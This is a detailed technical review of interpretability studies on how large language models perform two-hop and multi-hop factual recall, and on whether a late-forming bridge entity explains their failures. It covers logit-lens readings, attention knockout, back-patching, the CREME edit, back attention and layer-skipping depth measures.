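Liu and colleagues also examined individual questions for which both the first bridge entity and the final answer were decodable in Llama 3. The answer became decodable strictly before the bridge entity in 69.8 percent of 116 four-hop questions, 46.0 percent of 185 three-hop questions and 37.2 percent of 258 two-hop questions. They write that two-hop questions show no inversion, which is true of the averages but not of the individual questions. If the readings are accurate, then in more than a third of these two-hop questions, a chain through the bridge entity at the subject cannot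 explain the first appearance of the answer.

### Recall and extraction

Liu and colleagues extend work by Geva and others on single facts, describing parallel recall followed by selection. They add that recall runs in two directions. In vertical recall, successive MLP layers retrieve more and more facts about an entity at one position. In horizontal recall, the accumulated words of the text make certain later entities likely, even though the model hasn't gone through the entities in between.

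They write the probability of the final answer $e_n$, given the question, as a sum over routes. With slightly simplified notation,

$$P(e_n) \approx P(\text{chain})\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_{i-1}) + P(\text{direct})\,P(e_n \mid \text{direct}) + \text{other routes}$$

The number of hops could matter partly because the success rates of the hops multiply. If each hop succeeds 90 percent of the time, a two-hop chain succeeds 81 percent of the time and a four-hop chain 66 percent. Direct recall does not compound errors in this way, so its share of the correct answers could grow as chains get longer.

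They describe the early trace of the answer at the last token as an "intuition-like signal". This trace can only bias the final choice of answer. It can't affect the earlier subject tokens, where the two hops may still run in the usual order, because attention only passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

### How either order could be an artifact

Chance matches affect the bridge entity and the answer unevenly. The first decodable layer is the lowest layer at which any of many outputs names the entity, so accidental matches can only lower it. If random text from a low layer has a 10 percent chance of naming a certain country, the chance of at least one match over five such layers is 41 percent. Whichever entity has a common name will therefore tend to appear at an early layer.

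Liu and colleagues' raw data contain signs of this. In three-hop questions, the final answer was first decodable at the subject's last token at layer 2.6 on average in both models, earlier than the first bridge entity. A model seems unlikely to finish three look-ups by then, given that Vicuna needed six layers to recognize Diana. With the local filter, the averages rose to 5.1 in GPT-J and 6.8 in Llama 3, so many of the earliest matches were probably accidental. However, the filter favors outputs that resemble the question, whether or not they describe what the vector encodes.

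An early answer could also be a sensible guess from the form of the question. A question that asks for an official language has few likely answers, and "English" is a good guess before the model has identified any entity. If longer chains more often end in such categories, inversion would become more common with each hop even if the model worked through the chain every time. A simple control would be to change the subject so that the chain leads to a different answer, and check whether the old answer is still decodable at layer 4. Yang and colleagues' substitutions did this for the bridge entity.

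The expected order can also arise without a chain, if the model recalls Lennon from the title sooner than Ono. The reading prompt adds to this problem because it leads the model to describe whatever "x" stands for, which favors prominent facts such as the performer of a song.

I give the four-hop inversion less weight than the failed and reversed readings in two-hop questions, because it was found in only one model and nearly disappears under the stronger filter.

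### Several candidate bridge entities at once

A reading that finds one name can miss other candidates that the model also represents. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* used the logit lens to follow whole categories of words. Its 6,547 prompts, of 14 types, are about attributes of a celebrity's country of birth, such as its capital or calling code. For each prompt and layer, Shalev, Feder and Goldstein recorded the scores of all 117 countries in the data set, then fitted a linear model to predict the final scores of all the possible answers from these country scores.

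In LLaMA 2 13B, the country scores at layer 25 of 40 accounted for 86 percent of the variance in the final scores for the calling code's possible first digits. Averaged over question types, the countries' scores in the middle layers predicted the final answers better than the answers' own scores in those layers. In the higher layers, the country scores fell as the answer scores rose.

This is the expected order again, but for sets of candidates. It also weakens one objection to the single-name readings. If a model activates "yellow" and then "y" when asked for the first letter of a banana's color, both could be separate associations with "banana". That explanation is less convincing if the model activates yellow, brown and green, and then *y*, *b* and *g* in the same order of strength. Separate associations remain possible, because whatever makes a model favor France may also make it favor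 Paris, and the study did not test causes directly.

The same study included prompts about 100 invented people. A linear model fitted on the real celebrities still explained more than 30 percent of the variance on average, and 61 percent for calling codes in LLaMA 2 13B. The language models had no birthplace to recall for these people, so they may have guessed countries from the sound of the names. A decodable bridge entity can therefore be a guess, and the later stage seems to work much the same way on guesses as on facts.

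### Readings from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies mostly find the expected order, in which the bridge entity emerges before the answer. Liu and colleagues cite two examples from 2025, by Yao and others and by Zhang and others. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong logit-lens evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5 of a small trained model, at the transition between the hops.

The same pattern appears in DeepSeek V3, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave it small systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. When the model had to answer immediately, the logit lens showed the earlier values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, all at the answer position, across 500 examples. These values are arbitrary numbers, which are much harder to guess from the form of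 a question than a language or a country. But the model computed them from the prompt instead of recalling them, so the result does not show where it stores facts.

Newer reading tools have made the exact layers less certain. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the vector at a given layer affects later outputs, averages this over 1,000 prompts, and uses the result to translate the vector before applying the output step. Its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model. A follow-up post, *R-lens*, changed the calculation so fewer errors build up on the way to the lower layers. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the new version found "Japan" at layer 2, at the token "sushi", while the J-lens did not find it until layer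 14. This is only one example, but the 12-layer difference is larger than any average gap between bridge entity and answer in Biran and colleagues' six models.

The bridge entity sometimes doesn't appear in the hidden states. Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the residual stream on their two-hop tasks and found that the model sometimes produced the intermediate result on the way to the answer, but sometimes reached the right answer without any detectable sign of it. The direct pattern dominated where a roughly constant shift in the model's embedding space, the space of its initial token vectors, led from the subject to the final answer. In such cases, a model could reach the answer by adding one vector, without a separate first hop.

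Failing to find a signature is weaker evidence than finding one, because the tools differ so much in what they can detect. But the link with embedding geometry is an independent reason to expect a direct route on some tasks. If a model takes that route, it skips a stage and still answers correctly, so the order isn't necessary for that model and task.

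## Blocking, replacing and re-inserting the bridge entity

A model may represent John Lennon without using that representation to find Yoko Ono. To test this, experimenters change the representation and check whether the answer changes. They can block information about the song from reaching the end of the sentence, erase Lennon's representation from a hidden state, or replace it with someone else's. When a model answers wrongly, they can also move Lennon's representation to a lower layer and see whether the model then answers correctly.

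### Attention knockout

The model produces its answer from the vector at "is", and only attention can bring information about the song to that position. Attention gives each position a score, which the softmax function turns into a weight that sets how much information comes from that position. If an experimenter sets the score for "Imagine" to minus infinity, its weight becomes zero, and "is" receives nothing from it at that layer.

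Biran and colleagues applied this method, called attention knockout, to windows of seven layers, because models tend to spread such a transfer over several layers. If the model stopped giving the right answer, they inferred that those layers carried critical information. They combined knockout with two ways of detecting Lennon at "is". One was Patchscopes. The other used the logit lens to read what a layer added there and checked whether his name was the top token.

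At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, depending on the model. In all six models, the transfer was first detected, on average, after Lennon became decodable at "Imagine" and before Ono became decodable at "is". In LLaMA 3 8B, for example, Lennon became decodable at layer 8.9 on average, the transfer was first detected at layer 10.2, and Ono became decodable at layer 13.5.

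A chain would produce this order, but the pooled figures don't show how often knockout alone changed the answer. Knockout also can't show what information was blocked. A model that associates Ono directly with the song also needs information from "Imagine", so it would fail in the same way.

### Erasing the bridge entity

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to remove only the bridge entity. They worked with LLaMA 2 7B and the smaller OpenAlpaca 3B. At the last position of the question, they used the logit lens to convert the hidden state $x$ into a score for every token, $s = Wx$. They lowered the scores of the bridge entity's tokens to the lowest score in the vocabulary and kept the other scores as they were. Then they calculated the hidden state that came closest to producing these edited scores, $s'$:

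$$x' = x + W^{+}(s' - s)$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, which gives the best available match when no exact one exists.

Erasing the bridge entity between about layers 15 and 20 lowered the probability of the right answer in both models. Erasing it above layer 20 made little difference, as expected if the model had finished the second look-up by then. Erasing the same number of random tokens had almost no effect at any layer. The range of layers 15 to 20 agrees with the Patchscopes readings of LLaMA 2 7B, in which the bridge entity first became decodable at the last position at layer 15.3 on average.

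Random tokens are a weak control, though. Words with related meanings tend to have similar rows in $W$, so lowering the score of "Lennon" probably lowers the score of "Ono" directly, whether or not the model uses Lennon to reach the answer. Erasing a name that is equally related to Ono but isn't the bridge entity would have been a better comparison.

### Replacing Texas with California

Replacing the bridge entity is a stricter test than erasing it, because it should produce a specific new answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried this on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the bridge entity is Texas and the model correctly answers "Austin".

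They first had to find the model's representation of Texas. To do this, they trained a replacement model, which imitates the original's MLPs using 30 million features, units that often respond to a single recognizable concept. They then drew an attribution graph for the prompt, which shows the active features and how strongly each contributed to the others and to the output.

Manually grouping features with similar meanings revealed a two-hop path in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to activate a group that promotes the word "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to "Austin".

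Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely intact and Claude no longer answered with a capital.

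To replace the bridge entity, the researchers took California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". Nothing in that prompt points to Sacramento, so Claude must have retrieved it from the inserted features. In this case, the second look-up used the bridge entity as its input, as the "too late" argument requires, and one-step association can't explain the new answer. Replacements that were not US states could also change the answer, but some needed stronger activation.

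However, the experimenters choose how strong to make the California signal. A strong enough signal could outweigh a shortcut that contributes a lot in an ordinary pass, so the swap does not show how much the model normally relies on Texas to produce "Austin". If the shortcut could produce "Austin" on its own, the order of the stages would not be necessary even for this model and this prompt.

The example is also a selected one. Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming it is typical.

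### When the bridge entity appears in failed questions

The most direct test of the "too late" argument is whether the bridge entity appears later when the model gets the question wrong. For each model, Biran and colleagues collected 202 to 595 questions that the model got wrong even though it answered both single-hop questions correctly. The table shows the average layer at which the bridge entity first became decodable at "Imagine" for right and wrong answers, and the percentage of questions in which it was decodable there at all.

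| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Difference in layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 8.9 (56%) | 9.1 (41%) | +0.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 7.7 (49%) | 7.4 (48%) | −0.3 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.9 (46%) | 11.9 (46%) | +3.0 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 27.1 (63%) | 29.2 (57%) | +2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 (75%) | 4.9 (78%) | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 (73%) | 6.3 (61%) | +1.3 |

Only LLaMA 3 8B shows a large delay relative to its depth, so the bridge entity appearing late at "Imagine" can't be the usual reason for failure in every model. It could still explain some failures, since an average can hide a group of questions where the bridge entity appeared very late.

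Another weakness of the comparison is that Biran and colleagues did not pair right and wrong answers of the same question type. If a model fails more often on questions about obscure songs, and also needs more layers to recognize those songs, late recognition and failure will occur together even if neither causes the other. In LLaMA 2 7B, the bridge entity was decodable in 56 percent of right answers but only 41 percent of wrong ones, so a first hop that never succeeded may be a bigger problem in that model than one that succeeded late.

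They also found that information reached "is" at an earlier layer in failed questions in five of the six models. In LLaMA 3 70B, the average layer of first transfer fell from 29.1 to 20.1, while the bridge entity became decodable at "Imagine" only at layer 29.2. That would be a different kind of mistiming, in which information about the song reaches "is" before the model has identified Lennon. But the test was looser for failed questions, where any change in the answer's text counted as an effect. For questions answered correctly, knockout had to make the answer wrong. A looser test tends to register an effect at lower layers.

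Biran and colleagues could decode the right answer at "is" in 33 to 65 percent of the failed questions, depending on the model. This is the result that the "too late" account has the most trouble explaining. Some of these readings may come from the reading prompt, because the model can complete the second hop while processing it. If the rest are accurate, the model had already found the answer, such as Ono, but failed to output it, so a late bridge entity did not cause the failure.

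### Back-patching

To test the role of timing directly, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which gives lower layers access to something the model worked out higher up. The procedure for a failed question is:

1. Run the model on the question and save the vector at one position after a source layer.
2. Run the same question again, up to a lower target layer.
3. Replace the vector at the same position after the target layer with the saved one.
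4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the model's answer.
5. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers, and count the question as a success if any pair gives the right answer.

Suppose a 32-layer model identifies Lennon at layer 12 and can look up his spouse only at layers 6 to 11. In an ordinary pass, the model identifies Lennon one layer too late to look up his spouse. The table shows what changes if the output of layer 12 at "Imagine" replaces the output of layer 5.

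| Layers | Ordinary pass | After back-patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Process the song's title | Same, until Lennon replaces the output of layer 5 |
| 6–11 | Could look up a spouse, but have no Lennon | Receive Lennon and look up Ono |
| 12 | Identifies Lennon | Carries Ono forward |
| 13–32 | Have Lennon, but can't look up his spouse | Bring Ono to the output |

In this example, any target up to layer 10 could work, because layer 11 could still do the look-up afterwards. Any source from layer 12 upward could work as long as its output still represents Lennon.

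Biran and colleagues did this separately at "Imagine" and at "is". The number of possible pairs in a model with $L$ layers is $L(L-1)/2$.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Failed questions solved at "Imagine" | Failed questions solved at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
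| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

The success rates of 32 to 66 percent are high for an intervention that adds no knowledge and changes no weights. Biran and colleagues see them as strong evidence that upper layers sometimes lack the function the second hop needs.

### How much one success in hundreds of attempts shows

A question counts as solved if at least one pair works. If each pair had a 0.1 percent chance of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, trying 496 pairs would solve 39 percent of the questions and trying 3,160 would solve 96 percent. Neighboring pairs have similar effects, so the real rate of accidental solutions must be lower. But without a measured rate, it is hard to know how much of the 32 to 66 percent is accidental.

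The number of attempts can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia 6.9B has the highest rate at "Imagine" with only 496 layer pairs. A fairer test would choose one pair using half of the questions and apply it to the other half. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that only some pairs work and that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions unless one can choose the layers in advance.

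They also report that back-patching kept 100 percent of the correctly answered questions correct. This is weak evidence that back-patching is harmless, because a question counts as still correct if just one pair of source and target layers leaves the answer intact, and copying a vector down by one layer will usually leave it intact.

The layers at which back-patching worked only partly fit the "too late" account. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at "Imagine" worked best when the source was a lower layer, and Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model a better chance at the *first* hop. In the "too late" account, however, the first hop already succeeds, but too late. Patching into high target layers never worked, which is consistent with a deadline for the second look-up, but also with any other benefit that takes several layers to develop.

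Back-patching "is" solved more questions than back-patching "Imagine" in all four LLaMA models, but not in the two Pythia models. This fits the idea that the second look-up takes place at "is" and needs knowledge from lower layers. But the vector at "is" may already contain the answer, Ono. In every model, back-patching at "is" solved a share of failed questions within ten percentage points of the share in which the answer could already be decoded there. If these are largely the same questions, back-patching may only strengthen an answer that was present but weaker than another. Checking the overlap would be easy and would help distinguish a missing look-up from a weak one.

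Back-patching also adds computation. Copying the output of layer 12 to layer 5 sends the vector at "Imagine" through layers 6 to 12 a second time, so it passes through 39 layers in total. The extra computation might help with any hard question, whatever the order of its steps.

### Controls and replications

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, designed a control for the extra computation. They studied a different failure, in which a model ignores a clue in the prompt. One prompt mentions a fishing rod, then a bank, and asks whether the bank is a geographical feature. Gemma 2 9B often got such questions wrong when unrelated sentences were added. Lepori and colleagues argue that two processes race through the layers. One uses the fishing rod to interpret "bank", and the other passes the current representation of "bank" to the words of the question. If the second process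 happens too early, it passes on the wrong meaning.

Their evidence for a deadline is better than any available for two-hop questions. They blocked attention to the clue five layers at a time, and this reduced accuracy only in roughly the first half of the model. The model's final answer also became identifiable at around layer 20, about halfway up. A correct interpretation of "bank" that formed above those layers would come too late to affect the answer.

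Back-patching the vector at "bank" improved accuracy on all three data sets, which covered ambiguous words, renamed capital cities and the gender of people in various professions. In the control, frozen back-patching, they wrote the saved vector into every layer from the target up to the source. Other positions could then use the finished interpretation early, but "bank" itself received no additional processing. The gains were similar, so the improvement in this task came from making the interpretation available earlier, not from the extra computation.

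A control for the search over many patches added random noise to the vector instead, with twenty attempts at every second layer of the model's lower half. The noise helped far less than back-patching, but it was only 1 or 5 percent of the size of the original values, a much milder change than swapping in a vector from another layer. No single pair of layers did as well as choosing the best pair for each question, so the back-patching results also depend partly on the search.

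The frozen control would work for two-hop questions at "Imagine", but not at "is". No other position reads the vector at "is" before the model outputs its next token. If that vector stays fixed up to the source layer, the model continues from there exactly as before and outputs the same token. Every success at "is" therefore depends on rerunning some layers. The experiment can't show whether those layers retrieved a fact they had not retrieved the first time or just processed the same information for longer.

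Lepori and colleagues' findings may also not apply to two-hop questions, because the meaning of "bank" depends on a clue in the prompt, while the identity of Lennon's spouse is stored in the weights.

Support for back-patching also comes from models that take images. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) reports an experiment that copied later representations of image tokens into lower layers and did the same with text tokens in equivalent written prompts, which added just as much computation. In most combinations of model, task and number of patched layers, patching the images helped more than patching the text for a majority of layer pairs. So extra computation was not the main source of the gain. However, the study attributes the gain to image tokens coming to resemble text only in later layers, and written two-hop questions don't have that problem.

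In an earlier experiment with Vicuna 13B, Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated 1,104 two-hop questions and kept the 46 for which the model represented both facts correctly. They then inserted the representation of the first hop's result in place of the second hop's subject. This worked best when they inserted it at layers 6 to 16, almost regardless of which layer it came from. They suggest that by higher layers the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position, so the inserted entity can't affect it. The pattern is consistent with the model needing the bridge entity before a certain layer, but 46 questions covering eight combinations of relations are limited evidence.

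Liu and colleagues interpret back-patching differently. In their account, the model recalls entities in parallel and then selects among them. Back-patching restores the recall of later entities in lower layers, and knockout suppresses that recall. They examined questions that models answered incorrectly despite knowing each individual fact, and found that entities from later hops were less often decodable in lower layers, especially at the last token. In upper layers, the final answer often failed to stand out from the bridge entities. On this account, the model fails because recall or selection is too weak, so it could fail even if the bridge entity formed on time.

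### Errors that lateness does not explain

The wrong answers themselves give some indication of what went wrong. Li and colleagues sorted LLaMA 2 7B's errors on 200 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, and most fell into four groups:

- In 36 percent, the model gave the bridge entity as its answer. Asked for the head of state of an artist's country, it said "France".
- In 15 percent, the answer was of the right type but seemed unrelated to the bridge entity, such as "Italy" for the nationality of the American singer Donna Summer.
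- In 14 percent, the answer was close to the right one. For the capital of a song's country of origin, the United States, the model said "Los Angeles" or "New York".
- In 12 percent, the model took a shortcut. Asked for the home country of the sport of Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, it said "Italy" instead of "England".

They then used the logit lens on an example of each. Donna Summer never appeared. France and association football appeared, but more weakly than in the corresponding single-hop questions. Only the United States, in the question about the song, appeared too late, at the last layer. If that example is typical of its group, about one error in seven happened because the entity appeared too late. But the logit lens often misses entities in lower layers, so even this one may have formed before the last layer.

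Li and colleagues next looked for the part of the model that could correct such errors. For each failed question, they ran the second hop on its own, with the bridge entity named in the prompt. They then copied the output of one attention or MLP component at a time from this run into the two-hop run. Copying attention outputs at the last token in layers 18 and 19 raised the probability of the right answer most.

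Their correction method, CREME, makes this change permanent. It edits the attention output matrix at one of these layers so that the input the matrix received in the two-hop question now produces the output it gave in the single-hop one, while minimizing the effect on unrelated inputs. LLaMA 2 gave the right answer a higher average token probability than its original wrong answer in 59.5 percent of the test questions before editing and 87.5 percent afterwards. For paraphrases of the same questions, the figure rose from 35.7 to 52.9 percent.

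CREME is relevant to the question of order because it moves nothing to a lower layer. One example suggests that the copied output contains the bridge entity, not just the answer. Li and colleagues edited a model using a question about the country of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional detective. The bridge entity is the creator, Edgar Allan Poe. The edited model also correctly named Baltimore as the city where he died, where it had previously said "Paris". The edit used no information about where Poe died, so the layers above it probably retrieved that fact.

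If so, a bridge entity that arrives at layer 18 or 19 of 32 is not always too late. Across all questions that shared only the first hop with the edited one, the probability of the right answer rose by an average of 127 percent in LLaMA 2 and 361 percent in OpenAlpaca. It is less clear why the bridge entity fails to trigger the second look-up without the edit. It may have been too weak, or in a form the upper layers could not use. Training experiments can test these explanations more directly.

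### Back attention

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, propose that late bridge entities cause errors by competing with the answer. They reversed the usual wording and used prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The right answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria. On 568 such questions, in which all three entities were people, LLaMA 2 7B chose the right answer 52.3 percent of the time and the bridge entity 42.4 percent of the time. In the other 5.3 percent, it skipped the first relation and named the original person's spouse, which for Mozart would be Constanze.

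Yu and colleagues traced which parts of the model raised the scores of these names. Layers 7 to 20 mostly added general information about an entity, and layers 20 to 31 combined that information with a relation to select an answer. When the model wrongly chose the bridge entity, it had drawn heavily on the vector at "mother" at around layer 28. That left only layers 28 to 31 to combine Maria with "spouse". These layers raised Leopold's score, but the same information raised Maria's score more.

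Yu and colleagues note that this agrees with Biran and colleagues that the bridge entity arrives late. But it removes the sharp cutoff layer for retrieving the second fact. The last layers could still retrieve that fact, but too weakly to overcome the bridge entity, which was already close to becoming the output. This would explain why so many wrong answers are bridge entities, which a missing look-up alone doesn't explain. It also fits the failed questions in which the right answer was decodable at "is".

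As a remedy, Yu and colleagues propose back attention, a trainable version of back-patching. The model first completes an ordinary pass. An attention module added at a low layer then reads the hidden states of higher layers at all positions and adds its output to the low layer's input. The model runs again from that layer. The module learns which states to use, so nobody has to search for a working pair of layers for every question.

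The first test of back attention used sums of three numbers, in which the model has to add the first two before it can add the third. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8 percent accuracy. Back attention raised this to 93.8 percent, slightly above the 92.5 percent of a two-layer transformer. On this task, running one layer a second time can thus replace a second layer.

In four existing models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, only the new module, at layer 6, was trained. On Biran and colleagues' two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 47.8 percent in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8 to 40.1 percent in Mistral 7B, with similar gains in the other two. These gains can't be attributed to order alone, because each model was compared before and after training on the task, and the second run also adds computation. Comparison with a module of the same size that could read only its own layer would have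 separated these influences.

In the original LLaMA 7B, accuracy on three-number sums depended on the module's position. It was 67.1 percent without the module, peaked at 93.2 percent with the module at layer 6, and declined steadily as the module was moved higher. This decline would occur if only lower layers can perform the look-up, but it could also occur because a module at a higher layer leaves fewer layers to run again.

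The states the module learned to read provide more specific evidence. In the Mozart question, it read the states of layers 27 to 30 at "mother" and passed them to layer 6 at the last position. It learned this route in training, without anyone specifying which layers or words to use. Such a route from late to early layers should help if the bridge entity had formed in too late a layer, although Yu and colleagues show this for only one question. Looped transformers have such a route built in, and experimenters can replace the bridge entity between loops to test whether the next loop uses it.

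## Whether longer chains use more layers in large models

If each hop in a model uses its own layers, a four-hop question should use more layers than a two-hop question, and its last hop should happen in a later layer. Researchers have tested this by skipping, overwriting and reordering layers, and by comparing short chains with long ones.

### Skipping a layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and repeated many of them on other Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They first ran a prompt normally and recorded what each layer added to the residual stream. Then they ran it again without layer $s$, so that the next layer received the vector unchanged. If a later layer $l$ adds $c_l$ in the ordinary run and $\bar{c}_l$ in the second run, the effect of skipping $s$ is

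$$E(s,l) = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ did exactly what it did before, so it didn't need layer $s$. They took the highest value over all positions and ten math word problems, so that even a rare dependence would count.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping a layer in the second half changed this much less but affected the output about as much. The upper layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another. When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect at later ones, skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top.

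This is evidence against long chains that continue into the upper half of the layers, but compatible with a two-hop chain that ends before the middle. The bridge entity and the answer became decodable well before layer 40 on average in the Patchscopes readings of LLaMA 3 70B.

### Erasing a token

In a second test, residual erasure, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector at one token, after one layer, with an average vector that carried no specific information. If this changes the answer, higher layers were still using information from that token. In a calculation with several steps, the model should use the later numbers in higher layers, because it needs the earlier results first.

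They found no such delay. In an arithmetic example, all the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and then stopped mattering. For a two-hop question they called the picture "somewhat less clear", but the second half of the model again seemed to contribute nothing useful.

Erasure shows when the rest of the model stops reading from a token, but the model may still be using what it read. For example, the last position could copy three numbers at the same layer and then add them one after another. The skipping results make a long calculation of this kind unlikely in the upper half of the model, but a short one around the middle is still possible. The published figures also show only single prompts.

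### The depth score

To compare many questions, Csordás and colleagues reduced the skipping results to one number. If $e_l$ is the average effect of skipping layer $l$ on the layers above it, the depth score is

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's importance. In a four-layer model, importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a score of 2, while importances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a score of 3.

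Csordás and colleagues computed the score for 20 random questions at each hop count in MQuAKE and 20 at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of harder math problems. The score didn't rise with the number of hops or the difficulty. The smaller Llama model and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result. They concluded that the models process everything with a fixed amount of computation and don't break a problem into parts.

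That conclusion is too strong for two-hop questions. The score averages over everything the model does with the text, including grammar and recognizing names. If a tenth of the measured importance came from the chain, and an extra hop moved that tenth up by five layers, the score would rise by only half a layer. Twenty questions per hop count may be too few to detect such a small change.

The score also leaves out much of the most important step. Csordás and colleagues split the text at points within the answer, skipped layers for tokens up to the split, and counted only the effects on later tokens. If the layers at "is" look up Lennon's spouse, the score counts the effect of skipping them only on tokens after "Yoko", such as "Ono".

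A layer can also seem important simply because it adds a lot to the residual stream. Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, skipped single layers at different stages of training. In six training runs of a small Pythia model, skipping a layer changed the top prediction 29 percent of the time early in training and 37 percent at the end. Over the same period, the layers' contributions grew from 0.39 to 0.59 times the size of the residual stream. When Tao and colleagues scaled the missing contributions to the same relative size, the effect on the output was slightly smaller at the end than early on. The effect of skipping a layer therefore depends on both how much the layer adds and how strongly later layers respond to it.

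Even a perfect depth score might stay the same as hops are added, for a reason that supports neither view of two-hop questions. Liu and colleagues propose that models recall several entities in parallel, which would explain why some answers in MQuAKE become decodable before the bridge entity. If so, extra hops need not take extra layers.

### Larger models as stretched versions of smaller ones

More layers might allow more hops, or they might spread the same steps over more layers. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's hidden states. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model.

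They infer that the larger model takes smaller steps toward the same result. If so, adding layers wouldn't give a model much more room for a second hop, because both hops would shift to later layers. But the match also suggests that two separately trained models arrange their processing in a similar order, which is evidence about what training tends to produce. The study compared only one pair of models, and a good linear prediction of the whole vector could miss a small part that carries the chain.

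*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of its measures is the layer at which the model switches from mostly erasing features in the residual stream to mostly strengthening them. For the instruction-tuned models, the table gives the depth of this switch as a share of all layers. HellaSwag tests common sense, GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and AIME24 comes from a high-school math contest.

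| Model | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, 28 layers | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 7B, 28 layers | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 14B, 48 layers | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32B, 64 layers | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Hu and colleagues describe the share as largely constant across sizes and tasks. In all four models it is higher for GSM8K than for HellaSwag, but it doesn't rise further for the much harder contest problems. They also found no increase in models trained to write long chains of thought.

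These tasks are a poor test of hops within one forward pass. A model that writes out a solution can spread a long chain over hundreds of passes, each of which may need only one easy step. The measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. For one 1.5B model, the effective depth by a measure based on the logit lens was layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24.

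Some evidence suggests that fixed depth comes from how these models were trained. Csordás and colleagues trained 244-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic, and in the examples they examined, every model used more depth for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same kind of problems made little difference. So an ordinary transformer can learn to use more depth for later steps, even if training on general text doesn't usually lead it to do so.

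### Chains of family relations

Curth and colleagues controlled the number of hops more tightly. Each of their stories is a chain of family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model then has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". They generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 hops and tested five families of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Every answer was one of 14 single-token words.

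They used the logit lens at the last position to find the first layer where the right answer ranked highest. In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In four of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

Stacked stages would produce this pattern, but so could easier questions. If a model is more confident about a two-hop story, the right answer may stand out at a lower layer even though the model does the same amount of computation.

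Curth and colleagues therefore also used causal patching. They took stories about brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. Then they ran the changed story again with one vector from the original story put back at a single position and layer. If $D$ is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, the recovery is

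$$R = \max\left(0, \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original answer. Patching the changed word works until its information has been copied to other positions, while patching the last position works only once the information has arrived there. In the layers in between, the model is moving information through the story.

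In longer stories, information left the changed word at lower layers, and the models generally used more layers to combine the parts of the story, mostly because they started earlier. On average, information also began to reach the last position at lower layers in longer stories, but this second result didn't appear when Curth and colleagues repeated the test with more varied relations.

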